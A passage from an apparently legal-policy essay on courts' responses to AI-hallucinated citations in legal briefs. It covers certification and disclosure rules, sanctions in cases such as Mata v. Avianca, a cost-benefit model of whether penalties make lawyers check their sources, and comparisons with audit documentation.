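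Berman presents the two passages together in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*. They differ partly because the errors were different. Software would have flagged the invented cases in Dec's brief, but the cases in *Williams* were real. A program that only looked up their names would have passed them, so somebody had to read the opinions.

The judges seem to disagree about accurate briefs written by AI. If a lawyer has confirmed every citation and quotation in one, nothing in the Seventh Circuit's remarks suggests a problem, but Lagesen would presumably object that the lawyer had not done the thinking. She didn't need this point to decide her case, because the lawyer in it had certified, by signing, law that did not exist, and she cites no evidence that AI erodes lawyers' skills. But I think she is right that checking citations is not enough, because a lawyer who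 has worked through the law herself is more likely to notice a decision that the draft leaves out.

Lagesen's view that cite checking needs no law degree also seems to conflict with *Leiske*, where Will held that a lawyer can't leave the duty to a paralegal. The two views are compatible if a paralegal confirms that the cases exist, and a lawyer judges what they mean and remains responsible for both tasks.

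Lagesen's certification requirement for the replacement brief is stricter than any of the general rules. If the same lawyer files the brief, she must certify that she drafted it without generative AI, that she has read every source it cites, and that every source exists. The lawyer may still use Westlaw and Lexis for research.

### Checking the other side's citations

None of the certification rules requires lawyers to check their opponents' citations, though a competent lawyer would usually want to. In *Dec*, the government's lawyers also missed the fake cases, and the Seventh Circuit wrote that this gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". A California appeal court went further in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025). It fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations but awarded his opponents nothing, because they had not noticed the fabrications or told the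 court about them.

The opposing lawyer in *Williams* had complained in her answering brief about false law, and Lagesen awarded her client $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work. The two decisions give lawyers a financial reason to check. The award also shows how expensive checking can be for the other side. The lawyer had searched for quotations that did not exist and reread real cases to make sure she hadn't misunderstood them. Self-represented opponents can't recover lawyers' fees in Oregon, so they do such work unpaid.

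Even a lawyer with a strong motive to expose errors may not point out all of them. Lagesen's opinion includes a chart of problems with seven cases cited in the brief. The answering brief had challenged the use of three. One of the other four came with an invented quotation, which a court relying only on the answering brief would have missed. The lawyer may have noticed more than she mentioned, since winning an appeal does not require rebutting every citation.

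If the opponent doesn't object, the judge may adopt the error. The Supreme Court of Georgia found that the State's filings opposing a new trial contained citations that were false or did not support the argument, and that the trial judge's order denying the new trial contained more. Under a fair rule, lawyers would look up the authorities that matter to the dispute, but whoever cited them would bear the main responsibility. Otherwise a careless lawyer could impose hours of work on a careful one and then blame her for missing an error.

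### The dispute over disclosure

Disclosure could help courts and opponents decide which briefs to check. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10% of AI-assisted briefs contain a false citation, compared with 1% of others, and that a court can check 100 briefs out of 1,000. If 100 of the 1,000 used AI and all disclosed it, checking those would find about 10 faulty briefs, while a random sample would find about 2. If 800 used AI, checking 100 of those would still find about 10, but a random sample would find about 8. In general, disclosure is most useful for choosing which briefs to check when few of them use AI. With 62% of Texas attorneys already using it, much of that benefit may be gone.

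The gain is even smaller if careless filers are less likely to disclose AI use. Lawyers who know the local rules well enough to attach an AI certificate probably check their citations more often than those who don't.

Having to sign a certificate may also prompt a lawyer to check sources just before filing. Wang's sample certificate, for example, states that counsel manually reviewed every authority. An Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court order, *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025), gives transparency and accountability as its aims. Lagesen adds that the profession needs to know when AI caused an error in order to judge whether the technology is worth its risks. Certificates of use and non-use would also provide a count of filings made with AI, which the court records lack.

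Disclosing AI use does not show whether a filing is accurate, which is a serious weakness. If Dec's lawyer told the truth, a certificate that she did not use AI would have been correct even though her brief cited two invented cases. The passage may have come from someone else's AI and then been copied from brief to brief. Florida's representation would have covered those citations whatever their origin.

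In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that combined disclosure and certification. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed everything it produced. In June 2024, after public comments, the court decided not to adopt a special rule and reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, it disciplined a lawyer for hallucinated citations. The case shows that courts can punish lawyers without a disclosure rule, but not whether the certification would have prompted that lawyer to check the citations.

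Disclosure rules also burden people who have used AI harmlessly. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI disclosure, describes the Delaware case *Gupta v. Safko*, where a self-represented man's filings looked AI-generated but contained no clear hallucination. The court did not sanction him, but ordered him to certify any future AI use. People may reasonably fear that a judge will take a brief less seriously if it discloses AI use. The Canadian Federal Court's assurance that a declaration does not count against a party only partly addresses this fear, because a judge may still privately think less of the brief.

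Disclosure orders also raise a concern about confidential strategy. A man in Colorado argued that Wang's order intruded on his protected work product and compelled speech, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) reports that Wang rejected both arguments. The blog compares the certificate to the word counts and funding statements that courts already require. The comparison seems right for a sentence naming ChatGPT, but it is less convincing for an order like the one in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. April Ward and Minor Child*, where the state's Supreme Court demanded a lawyer's prompts after finding signs of a violation. Prompts can show what a lawyer thinks is weak in her own case, and courts have better reason to ask for them after an error than before one.

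Florida has banned local disclosure rules. Several circuits had adopted their own, and the state Supreme Court found the orders reasonable but thought the resulting "patchwork" unhelpful. Since June, Florida judges may not require people to disclose AI use or to certify accuracy in any other form.

That ban gives researchers a chance to measure the effect of disclosure rules. Every Florida circuit gained the same representation on the same day, but only some lost a disclosure rule. Researchers could check citations in random samples of briefs from before and after that day, and see whether errors rose more in the circuits that lost a rule. On the present evidence I prefer Florida's approach, mainly because it applies to errors whatever tool produced them, but I could change my mind if errors rose more in those circuits.

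### Penalties since Mata

| Date | Case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 |
| May 2025 | *Lacey v. State Farm*, federal court in California | $31,100 in fees and costs |
| September 2025 | *Noland v. Land of the Free* | $10,000 |
| December 2025 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, federal court in Oregon | $110,204.38 in total |
| March 2026 | *Dec v. Mullin* | Admonishment |
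| April 2026 | *Williams v. Honl* | $8,044.25 in the other side's fees |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche* | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| November 2026 | *Leiske v. Kidd* | $2,500, after an order in July to explain the errors |

The largest sums rose more than twentyfold in two and a half years, but the typical penalty did not. Much of a large total may compensate the other side, so the amount depends on how long the case lasted and what the opposing lawyers charge. The Oregon Court of Appeals has tried to make its fines more predictable. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, it fines lawyers $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation. One lawyer with 15 such citations could have paid $16,500, but the court reduced the fine because he was seriously ill.

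Some judges appear to consider whether a sanction will be reported to the regulator when they set its amount. California courts must notify the State Bar of most sanctions of $1,000 or more, and that notice may well worry a lawyer more than the money. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer to pay one cent less than that threshold.

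Candour has affected penalties at least as much as the number of errors. Before *Couvrette*, the same federal court dealt with a firm that had cited two fake AI-generated cases in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the firm satisfied the court by promptly admitting this and taking its own corrective steps. The lawyers in *Couvrette*, by contrast, had quietly deleted their fake cases and kept the arguments.

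Courts have good reason to penalize lawyers less when they admit their errors, because admissions stop false law from spreading and save time. But this leniency means that a lawyer who never checks her sources can expect a mild penalty if she admits the error quickly. The heaviest penalties may therefore do more to discourage cover-ups than to make lawyers check before they file.

Dismissal is the harshest response, and it falls on the client. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed two relatives' appeal in a dispute over family trusts because their lawyer's briefs were full of apparent hallucinations. Lagesen refused to dismiss in *Williams* because nothing suggested that the client had encouraged the use of AI. Her approach is fairer to clients, who usually cannot check the citations themselves.

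### Whether penalties make lawyers check

Judges impose these penalties partly on the assumption that lawyers will check more carefully to avoid them. A simple model shows when that would work. Let *P* be the chance that an unchecked brief contains a false citation, *q* the chance that the court finds out and imposes a penalty, *S* the size of the penalty, and *C* the cost of checking. A lawyer who cares only about money checks when

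P × q × S > C

The brief with thirty citations in the earlier example needs five hours of checking. At $350 an hour, roughly the average rate in *Williams*, *C* is $1,750. We assume that courts catch and punish half of the faulty briefs.

| Chance that an unchecked brief has a false citation | Penalty needed to make checking pay |
|---|---|
| 87% (GPT-5.1's citation error rate) | about $4,000 |
| 31% (the best GPT-4o's) | about $11,300 |
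| 5% | $70,000 |

So the penalty has to grow as AI improves, or lawyers will have less financial reason to check. Most recent fines would be too small even for the middle row. In practice, *S* also includes embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension, which could easily exceed any fine. If the client pays for the hours of checking, *C* is close to zero for the lawyer. But a lawyer who believes that AI doesn't invent cases will put *P* at nearly zero, and no penalty will influence her until someone tells her otherwise.

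The rising number of cases is the obvious evidence that sanctions do not deter. Charlotin's list has more American lawyers for roughly the first nine months of 2026 than for the previous three years combined. Oregon courts had already imposed the $110,000 total and the $10,000 fine when Lagesen warned on 29 April 2026 of "a rapidly escalating number of filings" with fabricated authority, according to the State of Oregon. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated erroneous court filings are 'rapidly escalating,' Oregon appeals judge warns* (2026) reports that the filings came from both lawyers and self-represented litigants.

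The number of faulty briefs can rise even if penalties work. If AI use triples and fear of sanctions halves the share of AI-assisted briefs with errors, the number still rises by half. Nobody can observe how many there would have been without the penalties. The UNC Law Library points out that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. Lawyers who have checked every citation since reading about *Mata* don't appear on any list.

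Self-represented litigants complicate the Oregon evidence because many have probably never heard of these decisions. Those who find the Oregon Judicial Department's notice can read a list of the state appellate courts' AI sanctions, including one against a self-represented party.

A falling count would not prove that penalties work either, because the count would also fall if AI improved or if judges grew tired of writing about the problem. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check random samples of filings from courts with different penalties, including filings nobody has complained about.

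### How auditors show that they checked

Auditors of listed companies in the United States face stricter certification rules. They must keep a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. A second reviewer from outside the audit team must approve the report before the firm issues it.

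The regulator's inspectors then review a selection of these files every year, whether or not a company has collapsed. In 2024 they found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Still, the inspections produce a failure rate, which can't be calculated from the courts' count of AI cases because that count has no denominator.

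In a few orders, courts have asked for something similar. In a Colorado federal case that Ropes & Gray describes, a magistrate judge recommended that the plaintiffs attach to every future filing a table that lists each citation, confirms that the authority exists and supports the point, and identifies where they found it. Such a table lets others check the citations much faster, and filling it in without opening the sources is harder than signing a single sentence. But AI could fill in the table too, and no one inspects a sample of filings to see whether the entries are true.

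### Which failures the rules can reach

A duty to check and a certification are both aimed at people who don't check. The certification adds little to the obligations a lawyer's signature already carries. In its July order in *Leiske*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) held that hallucinated law raises an inference of a violation under the existing rule. A specific sentence about citations is still useful because it tells self-represented litigants and inexperienced AI users what they must do, and makes "I didn't realise" a weaker excuse.

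People who check and still miss an error need a better method, but most of the rules don't prescribe one. The lawyers in *Pennantia* looked up every case but missed false quotations because they hadn't compared the wording. They might have signed Ontario's statement honestly. Will's order in *An v. Archblock* and Lagesen's certificate come closer to prescribing a method, because they direct the filer to the proposition or to the full source. A second reviewer, as in auditing, would also help catch such errors if they worked from the sources and not from the first person's notes.

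Disclosing AI use helps catch errors only indirectly, by alerting the opponent or judge. If either knows more than the signer, they could spot an error that the signer lacked the knowledge to recognise. Disclosure helps least when the opponent has no lawyer.

Certification doesn't give a lawyer knowledge she lacks. If she reads *Perconti* and sincerely believes that it supports her, she will sign any of these certificates in good faith. The older rule on competence fits her situation better. In California, a lawyer who lacks the learning and skill for a matter must consult or work with someone who has it, learn it in time, or refer the client elsewhere. Steven Schwartz's client in *Mata* would have been better off if Schwartz had followed a similar rule when he met an unfamiliar question of federal bankruptcy law. But a lawyer can follow the rule only if she recognises that her knowledge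 is inadequate, and one whose skill has faded gradually while AI produced good drafts may have no reason to suspect that it is.
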